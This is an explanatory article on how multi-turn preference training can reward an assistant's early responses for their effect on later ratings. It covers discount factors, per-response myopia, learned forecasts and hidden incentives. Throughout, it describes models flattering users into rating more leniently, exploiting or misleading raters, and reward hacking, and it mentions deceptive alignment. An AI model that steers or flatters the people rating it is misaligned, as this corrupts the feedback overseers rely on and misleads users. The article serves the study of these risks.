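# Cross-turn incentives in multi-turn preference training of dialogue models

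## How chat assistants are trained on ratings, and what it means to call that training short-sighted

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of documents. Later, people, or AI models standing in for them, judge the assistant's messages, and training makes the messages judged better more likely. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The broader term, preference training, also covers methods that don't use reinforcement learning.

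A turn is a user message together with the response to it, and what the assistant writes in early turns affects what the user later says, believes and approves of. If training reinforces each response only by its own rating, a response gets no extra reward for making the user easier to please two turns later. Researchers call such training myopic, or short-sighted. If ratings from later turns also count, training reinforces the early response partly according to its effect on those ratings. This creates a cross-turn incentive, which can favour a well-chosen question that leads to better advice, but also flattery that makes the person giving the ratings more lenient.

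### From a comparison to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave the standard description of the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. The models are long obsolete, but at the time people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

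The recipe has three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate responses to each prompt, which could be a single request or a stretch of conversation. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score.

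The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Write *x* for the history (everything said before the response), *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two candidate responses, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score. The formula gives the probability that a labeler prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

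Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the labeler chose, so it is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

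The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one history would not change any predicted comparison. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the example responses the contractors wrote averaged zero. Comparisons of this sort show which of two responses to the same history is better, but not whether one history is a better place for a conversation to have reached than another.

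In the third step the imitation-trained model becomes the policy, the model that training now alters, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability given the history. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

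where π is the policy and π with the subscript SFT is the imitation-trained model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and it guards against responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. (Their full objective has a further coefficient, gamma, which weights some ordinary next-token training mixed in along the way. It is unrelated to the discount factor that usually goes by the same letter in reinforcement learning.)

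Later methods simplified the training process. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three. Direct preference optimization builds the Bradley-Terry formula into the policy's loss function and needs no separate reward model. Identity policy optimization works on the pairwise preferences directly, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label that marks an output as desirable or undesirable for its input. In their basic form, all three train on judgments of an output for a given input, and the data don't include how the user would have replied.

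### One prompt, one response, end of episode

Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, and a choice is credited only with rewards from the same episode. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in what they call a "bandit environment", where each episode covers a single response. The program draws a random customer prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. They ran 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 different prompts.

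Some of those prompts were conversations already under way. Chat made up 8.4% of the customer prompts in the comparison data. In one of the paper's illustrative examples, an assistant has offered help, the user has said they would like to cancel a subscription, and the text ends where the assistant's reply should go. In another, a sarcastic chatbot named Marv has answered two questions and faces a third. The policy wrote only the next reply. The episode did not reinforce the earlier lines, whoever had written them, and no real or simulated user responded to the new one. The next episode began with another prompt drawn at random. Training on these conversations was therefore not multi-turn in the sense that matters for incentives, because credit never passed from one response to another.

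Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount within a response, so the score that arrived after the last token counted in full towards the first. Training could therefore reinforce an opening sentence for setting up a strong ending, but it took no account of anything after the response.

Labelers rated answers to prompts that customers had written, and had to guess what those customers wanted. If an answer made a customer more trusting or more dependent, that effect could not change the score unless a labeler predicted it and rated the answer higher or lower because of it.

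### Leaving the foresight to the overseer

The idea that a system might be safer if it looks no further than the next judgement predates InstructGPT by several years. In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano, who later led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, proposed an "approval-directed" agent. For each available action, this agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after considering the action at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. In Christiano's example of chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it plays badly if the overseer is weak at chess. The quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions is limited by whichever is less able, the agent or the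 overseer.

The agent's choices still take the future into account, through the overseer's ratings. Christiano advised the overseer to rate one action above another whenever she expects it to have better consequences, so she predicts the consequences and the agent only has to predict her rating.

Suppose the agent could make a remark that would lead the overseer to rate it more generously for the rest of the week. An agent that adds up its ratings over the week has a reason to make the remark. The approval-directed agent compares actions only by the rating each would receive now, so it gives no weight to later ratings. It will make the remark only if the overseer, thinking it over in advance, approves, and few people approve of a plan to influence their ratings this way. An essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory writing about AI alignment, groups this design with an agent that does what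 the user would tell it to do and one that does what the user would prefer it to do. The essay calls all three "act-based" because they serve the user's short-term preferences about the next act.

Christiano and his commenters found several gaps in this argument early on. An agent that looks only one action ahead can still exploit the present rating. If it searches widely enough, it may find an action whose mere description misleads or overwhelms the overseer into approving. If the overseer enters her rating only after the action has had its effects, the action may have influenced her opinions and so helped produce its own rating. She may also approve of an action because similar actions have turned out well before. If "turned out well" meant that people were pleased afterwards, her judgement can reintroduce a habit of steering people without the agent looking ahead at all.

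Per-response training closely resembles this design. The response is the action, the labeler is the overseer, the reward model predicts the overseer's rating, and PPO trains the policy to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Christiano's retrospective *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes the simplest plausible strategy for alignment in nearly the same terms: people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training makes highly rated actions more common. In reinforcement learning terms, per-response training has a discount factor of 0 between turns.

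The resemblance is weakest in how much foresight the raters use. A contractor working through a queue of prompts does not consider each response at length. Ouyang and colleagues at one stage asked labelers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would end up using the outputs. They replaced it with narrower questions about the text itself, such as whether a response contained violent content. Some foresight remained, since the instructions for their final evaluations count it as helpful to ask for clarification when a request is too confusing. A clarifying question is worth very little until the user answers it, so a labeler who rates it highly is looking one turn ahead on the model's behalf. Training on ratings that deliberately take later consequences into account, or non-myopic approval, extends the same idea.

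### Short-sighted over what?

InstructGPT's training was far-sighted over one unit and short-sighted over the next, so calling it "myopic" without naming the unit is imprecise. There are at least four units to consider. Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for opening a café.

| Credit stops at the end of | What can earn credit | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| the token | predicting the next token of a given text | making the rest of the sentence easier to write |
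| the response | an opening remark that sets up a persuasive verdict on the café | what the user writes back, and how the next response fares |
| the conversation | a question about rent that improves the advice three turns later, or praise that makes the user rate that advice more kindly | whether the user returns tomorrow, and in what frame of mind |
| the series of conversations with one user | whatever raises the user's ratings over weeks, including trust, habit and dependence | effects on anyone else |

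Next-token training belongs in the first row. The document continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model predicts, so the model cannot improve its score by changing what follows. InstructGPT belongs in the second row, as an example of per-response myopia. Cross-turn incentives begin in the third row. They can encourage both the praise and the question about rent, because a rule that only adds up later ratings does not distinguish between them.

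The designer of a training set-up chooses what counts as an "episode". It is a single response in the InstructGPT set-up, but a whole conversation in set-ups that score whole conversations. The reassurance that a model "only optimises within the episode" therefore changes its meaning when the designer lengthens the episode.

### A dispute about planning

In late 2022 and early 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, contributors to AI safety forums argued over whether RLHF "breaks myopia". Much of the disagreement came from this ambiguity.

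One side held that RLHF obviously trains a model to look beyond the next token. A base model, which has had only next-token training, learns to predict one token at a time. RLHF scores the whole output, so a model does better if its choice of each token takes later tokens into account. The proponent of this view compared it to fine-tuning a model by reinforcement learning on a game in which human players always make the same weak move. A capable enough model will stop copying that move because another one leads to a better result at the end.

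The other side agreed about the game but denied that anything important followed from it. Base models learn from text written mostly by people pursuing goals, so predicting that text well already means reproducing goal-directed behaviour. RLHF, on this account, comes close to predicting the next token of a highly rated output. More importantly, myopia had become a topic because of concern about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has an aim that lies beyond training. A model that optimised over a single episode and had no aims beyond it would not raise that concern.

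The first speaker was talking about the step from token to response, and the second about what happens after the episode. Both can be right, because InstructGPT's training rewarded early tokens for their effect on later ones but gave no reward for anything after the response ended. The same disagreement arose in the comments on Christiano's essay. One commenter complained that RLHF had "removed a very valuable property called myopia". Another replied that base models are neither more nor less myopic than RLHF models in the relevant sense, and that people's use of the concept was "mostly incoherent".

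That verdict is fair to the debate but seems too harsh on the concept, which is clear enough once someone specifies the unit over which the model optimises. Neither party said much about the unit between theirs, the turns of a conversation with one person, which matters a good deal for a chat assistant. The second speaker's reassurance covers a model that optimises over one response. If the episode instead lasts forty turns and the user also supplies the ratings, a model could still count as short-sighted while spending the first ten turns making that user more compliant.

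Defenders of RLHF came close to agreeing with the other side when they accepted that it can teach a model to mislead the person rating its current output. One participant in the discussion under Christiano's essay gave the extreme case of outputs that drive people insane so that they give a good rating. Per-response myopia does not prevent this, because a model trained only on the present rating can still exploit that rating, as the approval-directed agent could.

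### Short-sighted training and short-sighted models

"Myopic" can describe a training procedure or a trained model. One can check whether a procedure is myopic by reading the code to see which rewards reinforce which choices. Calling a model myopic is a claim about how the network arrives at its output, which the code does not settle. A participant in the same comment thread distinguished what a model is optimized *for* from what the model itself *is optimizing*. According to the participant, people know the first, which is prediction error for a base model and reward for an RLHF model, but they do not know what either model is optimizing, if anything.

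Training that rewards only next-token prediction can still produce a model that looks ahead. After the words "the animal in the cage is", a base model has to predict "a" or "an", and to do this well it has to represent something about the animal that will be named. This is compatible with a narrow sense of myopia, in which the model never makes a worse prediction now to make a later one easier, but it rules out a model with no representation of what comes later.

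Imitation opens a wider gap between short-sighted training and the behavior it produces, because a model can learn to act in ways that make sense only over several turns. Another commenter asked why anyone should regard a base model as myopic when it is trained to copy text from people who were not. Novels, negotiations and sales calls are full of remarks that pay off several exchanges later. A model can reproduce such a remark because people in that position tend to write it, even if no reward from the later payoff ever reached the model. The example responses in the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe could teach the same kind of habit, as could a labeler's preference for clarifying questions.

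Behaviour alone seldom shows which kind of model one has. Suppose a model is prompted to pick at random between option A, an insult, and option B, a greeting, and it picks B more often. It may be avoiding an insult it would have to write a few tokens later, or it may be reacting to the insult next to the letter A in the prompt. Contributors to the forum debate who tried a test like this first took the preference for B as a sign of planning, but later withdrew that interpretation. The inference also fails in the other direction, because a reward that spans a whole conversation gives a model an incentive to plan, but the model may be too weak, or its training too brief, to learn how.

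Per-response myopia removes the direct reward for steering, but imitation and the raters' own tastes can still cause it. Whether myopia removes even that reward depends on details of the training set-up, including who wrote the conversation history before each response. The remaining questions are under what conditions the ratings of later responses reward earlier ones, and whether a model trained under those conditions learns to plan a conversation for the user's benefit or to influence the user's judgement.

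## How a rating on a later response can reward an earlier one

Reinforcement learning turns ratings into changes in a model through a formula called the policy gradient, and the formula shows where a later rating can enter. Write $x_t$ for the history before the assistant's response number $t$, $y_t$ for that response and $r_t$ for its rating. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the formula this general form:

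$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)\right]$$

The factor on the right is the direction to move the model's parameters, θ, to make the response more likely. The credit term, Ψ, scales that move, so a large positive credit raises the response's probability a lot and a negative credit lowers it. The 𝔼 means that training averages over many conversations. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to run, but the formula doesn't depend on the task, and the PPO algorithm used to train InstructGPT has the same structure.

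Suppose a conversation has two turns and the designer wants the sum of the two ratings to be as high as possible. The gradient then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) \;+\; r_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) \;+\; r_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2) \,\big]$$

The middle part is the cross-turn incentive, because in it the rating of the second response multiplies the training update for the first. A training method creates a direct incentive of this kind only if it keeps that part, and the strength of the incentive depends on the part's weight.

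The formula has no matching part in which the first rating multiplies the push on the second response. The first rating is already fixed when the policy writes its second response, so it would multiply the push on every possible second response by the same number. Those pushes cancel on average because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one. For the same reason, training algorithms can subtract an average from the credit without changing the average update.

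### Five ways to assign the credit

The simplest method takes the conversation history from a dataset and credits the response with its own rating. InstructGPT was trained this way, and the method is still in use. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model on 10,000 samples of conversation with patients. For each history, the policy wrote 16 candidate replies, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists scored them. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the credit for each reply was its score minus the average of the 16. Each episode contains only one response by the policy, so no later rating can reward an earlier response. The policy can still exploit the rating of that one response. When the reward model was the only source of reward,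 the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

Alternatively, the policy can hold the whole conversation with a real or simulated user, while each response still gets only its own rating. The first response now influences the second rating, but the training rule drops the middle part of the gradient, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. *REVES* (2026) describes a current version, "pooled per-response" credit, which treats every response from a batch of conversations as an independent sample. A response gets no direct credit for later ratings, though it can still affect which histories the policy later trains on.

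Training can fail if a response gets no credit for later rewards. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks that involve a simulated user, such as booking a trip that suits the user's preferences. A clarifying question may earn no reward itself but contribute to a later success, as when it narrows down the answer in a guessing game that the team used only for evaluation. When each turn received only its own reward, training soon collapsed, and the team left this setting out of its main comparison. The rewards were for progress on the task and many turns scored zero, so the collapse doesn't show that training would also fail if a rater gave every response a meaningful score.

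A third option adds later ratings to the response's own, with less weight on more distant ones:

$$\Psi_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The gradient again includes its middle part, weighted by γ. Ratings more than about 1/(1 − γ) turns ahead count for little, so a γ of 0.9 covers roughly ten turns. Schulman and colleagues treat γ mainly as a way to reduce noise, since more unrelated events affect rewards that are further ahead. A team could therefore choose γ to keep training stable and unintentionally set how strongly training rewards the model for influencing the user.

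An earlier response can also get credit for a later one when every response receives a single reward for the whole conversation. That reward may be one judge's verdict at the end or the mean of the ratings for each turn. With a mean over two turns, half of the second rating goes to the first response. *REVES* calls this scheme "trajectory-level broadcast" and objects that it gives the same credit to responses of very different quality. *RTPO* (2026) adds that conversations with the same opening can be in quite different states a few turns later. The difference between their final rewards then reflects both the quality of a response and the state the conversation was in before it, and the state can matter more. Both objections concern how well training can identify the responses that mattered. A flattering remark in a highly rated ten-turn conversation gets the same credit as the nine other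 responses, so training needs many conversations to single it out, but the incentive to flatter remains.

The last arrangement again gives each response only its own score, but the score comes from a model that has learned to predict how the rest of the conversation will go. An accurate prediction equals the average of the discounted sum above, so using it as the credit term gives the same gradient on average. Schulman and colleagues list both this expected future reward and the rewards themselves as possible credit terms.

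### A warning and a clarifying question

In an invented example, a user is about to sign a five-year lease on a café. If the assistant warns that the rent looks too high for the likely takings, the user rates the warning 0.6, but it leaves them in a worse mood and they rate the next response 0.5. If the assistant says that the plan sounds great, the user rates this only 0.5 because it is a little empty, but it puts them in a generous mood and they rate the next response 0.9.

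The warning's credit is 0.6 + 0.5γ and the reassurance's is 0.5 + 0.9γ. The reassurance is rated 0.1 lower than the warning, but the response one turn later is rated 0.4 higher, so the reassurance gets more credit when γ exceeds 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

In the other conversation, a user asks how to cut a café's costs without saying what they are. If the assistant guesses, the user rates that response 0.5 and the next one, which builds on the guess, 0.4. If the assistant asks what the rent is, the user finds the question mildly annoying and rates it 0.3, but the user's answer makes the next response much better, and that one gets 0.9. The total reward is 0.5 + 0.4γ for guessing and 0.3 + 0.9γ for asking, so asking gets more reward when γ exceeds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

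| Arrangement | Credit for the first response | Warning / reassurance | Guess / question |
|---|---|---|---|
| dataset history, own rating | $r_1$ | **0.60** / 0.50 | **0.50** / 0.30 |
| self-generated history, own rating | $r_1$ | **0.60** / 0.50 | **0.50** / 0.30 |
| own rating plus later ratings, γ = 0.9 | $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2$ | 1.05 / **1.31** | 0.86 / **1.11** |
| mean rating of the conversation | $(r_1 + r_2)/2$ | 0.55 / **0.70** | 0.45 / **0.60** |
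| accurate forecast, γ = 0.9 | predicted $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2$ | 1.05 / **1.31** | 0.86 / **1.11** |

The arrangements that favour the useful question also favour the empty reassurance, and those that favour the warning also favour the guess. The question and the reassurance are both followed by a rating of 0.9, which counts the same in the sum even though it reflects better advice after the question and a more lenient judge after the reassurance. Choosing γ carefully doesn't solve this. With these ratings, a γ of 0.3 rewards the reassurance (0.77 against 0.75) and still penalises the question (0.57 against 0.62). The γ above which a response is rewarded depends only on how much the response loses now and gains later, not on why the later rating rose, so other invented ratings could give the question the lower threshold.

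Schulman and colleagues define the later gain as the expected reward a given number of steps ahead if the policy takes a particular action now, minus the expected reward at that step if the policy chooses as it usually does. Suppose the policy warns half the time and reassures half the time. The average second rating is 0.7, so reassurance raises it by 0.2 and a warning lowers it by 0.2. Reassurance is 0.05 below average on the first rating, so its total advantage is −0.05 + 0.2γ, which is positive when γ is above the same threshold of 0.25. The value of γ determines how much of the 0.2 gain in the second rating is credited to the first response.

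### A single-response method that looks ahead

The learned forecast needs a closer look because its training loop is so easy to mistake for a short-sighted one. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, developed it at Meta for assistants that should bring about some outcome, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. Their method runs in rounds:

1. Deploy the current policy and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
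2. For each response in the logs, add up the discounted rewards that followed it.
3. Train a reward model to predict this total from the history and the response.
4. Take histories from the logs, let the policy write candidate responses to each, score them with the reward model, and update the policy with ordinary single-response GRPO.
5. Deploy the new policy and start again.

Step 4 looks just like the training of Baldo and colleagues' counselling model, with one response per episode and no reply from a real or simulated user. Later turns affect training through step 3, because the score for a response already includes what tended to follow similar responses. An engineer who read only the code for step 4 would therefore conclude that γ was 0. To tell whether a procedure is myopic, one must also know what its reward model learned to predict.

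Jiang and colleagues prove that this shortcut is sound under ideal conditions. If the forecast is exact for the current policy, and at every history the new policy's responses have, on average, at least as high a forecast as the current policy's, then the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation, from any starting point. The forecast assumes that the current policy will write the remaining responses, so a response's credit depends on what that policy can do. A model that asks about the rent but cannot use the answer might get 0.4 for its next response instead of 0.9. The forecast for asking then drops to 0.66, below the 0.86 for guessing, and training discourages asking. The forecast is also unreliable for responses unlike any in the logs, so Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting conversations in a variety of styles.

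The experiments tested the forecast method on six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on both sides, 400 conversations per round and a γ of 0.9. Reward came only at the end of a conversation. One comparison method was short-sighted: it applied GRPO to each turn separately, with γ set to 0. On scenarios held out from training, the forecast method scored 0.70 against 0.58 in a game about dividing a pool of items, and 0.65 against 0.55 in a negotiation between two project partners. The two methods were almost level on a price-haggling task (0.55 and 0.54), and the short-sighted method was slightly ahead on a task about sharing camping supplies (0.46 to 0.45). These scores are averages over three training runs, and some of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. Foresight seems to have helped most where there were several issues to trade off.

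In the item-division game and in a job-offer negotiation, the trained policies also revealed their own priorities less often and made more use of what the other side had disclosed. Nobody had taught them these tactics, which pay off only in later turns. The experiment shows that a learned forecast can be used to credit earlier turns for later rewards. It doesn't test whether a model would learn to make a user more inclined to rate it well, because the reward in these tasks was the model's own share of the deal.

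### What same-history comparisons leave open

The worked examples treated 0.5 and 0.9 as meaningful on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't guarantee that, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same history. Take any reward model *r* and add to each score an amount *f*(*x*) that depends on the history alone:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

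*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two such reward functions equivalent. It shows that they predict the same preferences and that they lead to the same optimal policy when each episode is one response. The cancellation described earlier explains the second result. Within one episode, *f*(*x*) is the same for every response the policy might write, so it does not change how those responses compare.

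With two turns the credit for the first response becomes

$$r'_1 + \gamma r'_2 = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + f(x_1) + \gamma f(x_2)$$

The term *f*(*x*₁) still doesn't affect the choice of first response, because the first history is fixed before that response. But the second history contains the first response and the user's reply to it, so γ*f*(*x*₂) acts as a bonus or penalty on the first response, and the comparisons don't determine its size. In the café lease example with γ at 0.5, reassurance leads the warning by 0.95 to 0.85. Suppose the reward model scores every response 0.3 higher when the assistant has just given a warning. Its predictions for same-history comparisons all stay the same, but the warning's total rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the warning now beats reassurance.

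Adding one point to every score changes no comparison between responses, but it raises the sum over turns by one point per turn, so a policy that can keep the user talking is rewarded for doing so. Subtracting a point from every score would reward it for ending the conversation early. Averaging the scores over turns instead of summing them removes this effect for a constant, but not for an amount that varies with the history.

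The problem arises whenever scores from a reward model built for single responses are added or averaged across turns. Baldo and colleagues did this in a further experiment, where the policy talked with a simulated user and the reward was the mean score of its replies. Subtracting a group average, as GRPO does, doesn't solve the problem, because conversations that share an opening soon have different histories. Direct preference optimization has a similar problem. The reward implied by its policy omits a term that depends only on the history. This omission doesn't affect a comparison between two responses to the same history, but it would affect a sum across turns.

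Some reward models score a response relative to another response. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a spoken-dialogue model that compares the policy's response with a reference response to the same history, because many qualities of speech are hard to rate on an absolute scale. This is a sensible way to rate a single response. But if a developer summed these scores over a conversation, an early response would earn credit for leading to a point where the reference response is weak, whether or not that helped the user.

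Comparing whole conversations removes most of the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons of complete episodes would reveal if raters followed the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly, with the discounted total of an episode in place of a single score. Apart from situations that can never occur, the only freedom left is to add terms of the form

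$$\gamma \Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

where Φ assigns a number to each history, with the same number for every opening and zero once the conversation is over. In a discounted sum, what one turn adds the next takes away, and only a constant remains. This leftover freedom therefore cannot change which policy is best, whereas an arbitrary *f*(*x*) can. Absolute ratings, such as marks out of ten, would also put different histories on one scale. But the scale would then include the rater's generosity at each point in the conversation, which is just what the reassurance improved.

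### Foresight that raters supply

Adding up scores may be unnecessary if the rating of a single response already reflects its consequences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) points out that the published methods for training ChatGPT and similar assistants treat each response as a separate problem, even though these assistants hold conversations of many turns. This amounts to setting γ to 0, which the paper calls an "unexplained decision". Comparisons of single responses give no basis for this choice, because γ then has no effect on the reward model that training produces. But in most tasks with several steps, the choice of γ changes which policy is best.

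They propose to reinterpret what labelers are doing. The usual reading is that a labeler prefers the response with more immediate merit. On their reading, she prefers the one that departs less from the best available course. Let *V*\*(*x*) be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from history *x* onward, and *Q*\*(*x*, *y*) the total if the assistant first writes *y* and then continues in the best possible way. The difference is the optimal advantage:

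$$A^*(x, y) = Q^*(x, y) - V^*(x)$$

This quantity is zero for the best response and negative for any other. If labelers use it to compare responses, the reward model learns it too, up to the arbitrary *f*(*x*). Choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is then the best long-run policy, even though it involves scoring only the next response.

Suppose that the four ratings in the café-costs example are the real merit of each response, and that the guess and the question are the only options. A labeler who looks at immediate merit compares 0.5 with 0.3 and tends to choose the guess. A labeler who judges each response by the best course that can follow it compares totals, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the guess and 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 for the question. The question's advantage is then zero and the guess's is −0.3, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks the question about 57% of the time. A model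 trained only on her comparisons learns to ask the question, even though it never receives the later 0.9 as a reward.

If the reward model has learned the optimal advantage exactly, with a best score of zero at every history, then γ doesn't matter, because the highest possible total of future scores is zero from every history. A learned approximation won't have this property exactly. Knox and colleagues tested the consequences in small grid worlds, using artificial preferences generated by their own theory. When they added up the approximate scores as if they were rewards, the policy could become biased towards ending the task or towards going round in circles to avoid ending it. Choosing the best-scoring action at each step avoided this problem. On this account, the standard practice of rating and reinforcing each response separately is the right way to use what the labelers provide, and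 adding such scores across turns would be a mistake.

For the argument to hold, a labeler has to foresee how the user will reply and what could follow, and she has to judge the response as if the assistant will handle the rest of the conversation perfectly. If the assistant is bad at using answers to its questions, she will overrate the questions. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that this model of preferences fitted a set of human choices better than the usual one, but they caution that it doesn't describe all human preferences. It probably doesn't fit hurried contractors well, since they may look a turn ahead when they see a good clarifying question but will seldom work out where a conversation is likely to be in ten turns.

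The rater's idea of a good outcome also matters. In the café lease example, a labeler who expects the user to lose their savings can rank the warning first, even if she foresees lower ratings for the rest of the conversation. A labeler who wants to keep the user pleased will rank the reassurance first, and training on her comparisons will teach the model to flatter even when γ is 0. A forecast fitted to the user's later ratings can't reflect this difference in judgement, because it scores the reassurance higher whenever reassured users have tended to rate the next response more generously.

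## Whether rating each response separately removes the incentive

Setting γ to 0 drops the term that credits an early response with a later rating. The early response still affects that rating, though, so a model whose early responses made users rate more generously would still get better ratings overall. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced terms for this situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They studied learning systems that change the data they will later receive, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like to click on.

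Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour at a rate above chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its training was too short or the behaviour was too hard to learn. The behaviour can also still occur by accident when the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide a system's incentive to change people's preferences rather than reward the system for keeping those preferences fixed, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

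An incentive to influence later ratings exists whenever an early response in a conversation can affect them. Rating each response separately can hide this incentive but can't remove it. Whether it stays hidden depends on the whole process of building an assistant, including how the developer collects ratings and decides which version to release.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues designed a test so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive it reveals. The learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on this choice and on its previous one, which it cannot observe:

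| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating means giving up some reward now to make the next reward higher. Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point, so it is worthwhile for a learner with γ above 1/2. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A learner with γ at 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Reassuring the café owner about the lease has the same structure, since it lowered its own rating by 0.1 and raised the next one by 0.4.

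The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained it using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with γ set to 0. The policy almost always learned to defect.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners trained side by side, and at regular intervals the outer loop replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, scoring each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. Each learner still trained with γ at 0, but large populations with short intervals often ended up cooperating. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to cooperate steadily. These score 0 while steady defectors score −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperators, and short intervals give it more chances to do so.

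Part of the explanation is that the outer loop can optimise over a longer period than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a different outer loop, which used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of rewards over recent steps. Cooperation appeared when the sum covered more than one step and disappeared when it covered only one. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its present reward includes the benefit of its earlier choice.

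Q-learning can make this mistake without any outer loop. With γ at 0, it keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous choices, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But a learner that tends to repeat its previous choice mostly earns 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

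In a larger set of runs, that result occurred in only 10 of 30, and only with a contrived start. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and began the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without this start, it always learned to defect.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a visitor would click, and the site put that article at the top. Readers of the visitor's type then became more interested in the article's topic, an effect modeled on the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. They also became more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the topic interested them. Training directly rewarded the network only for accurate predictions,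 not for changing its readers.

Readers changed even under ordinary training, because the simulation was built that way. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training with 20 networks, copying the most accurate ones every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. A more accurate recommender might change its audience faster for that reason alone, so they also compared networks at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in the audience above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Accuracy was the measure of success throughout, and a network can improve it by making its readers more predictable.

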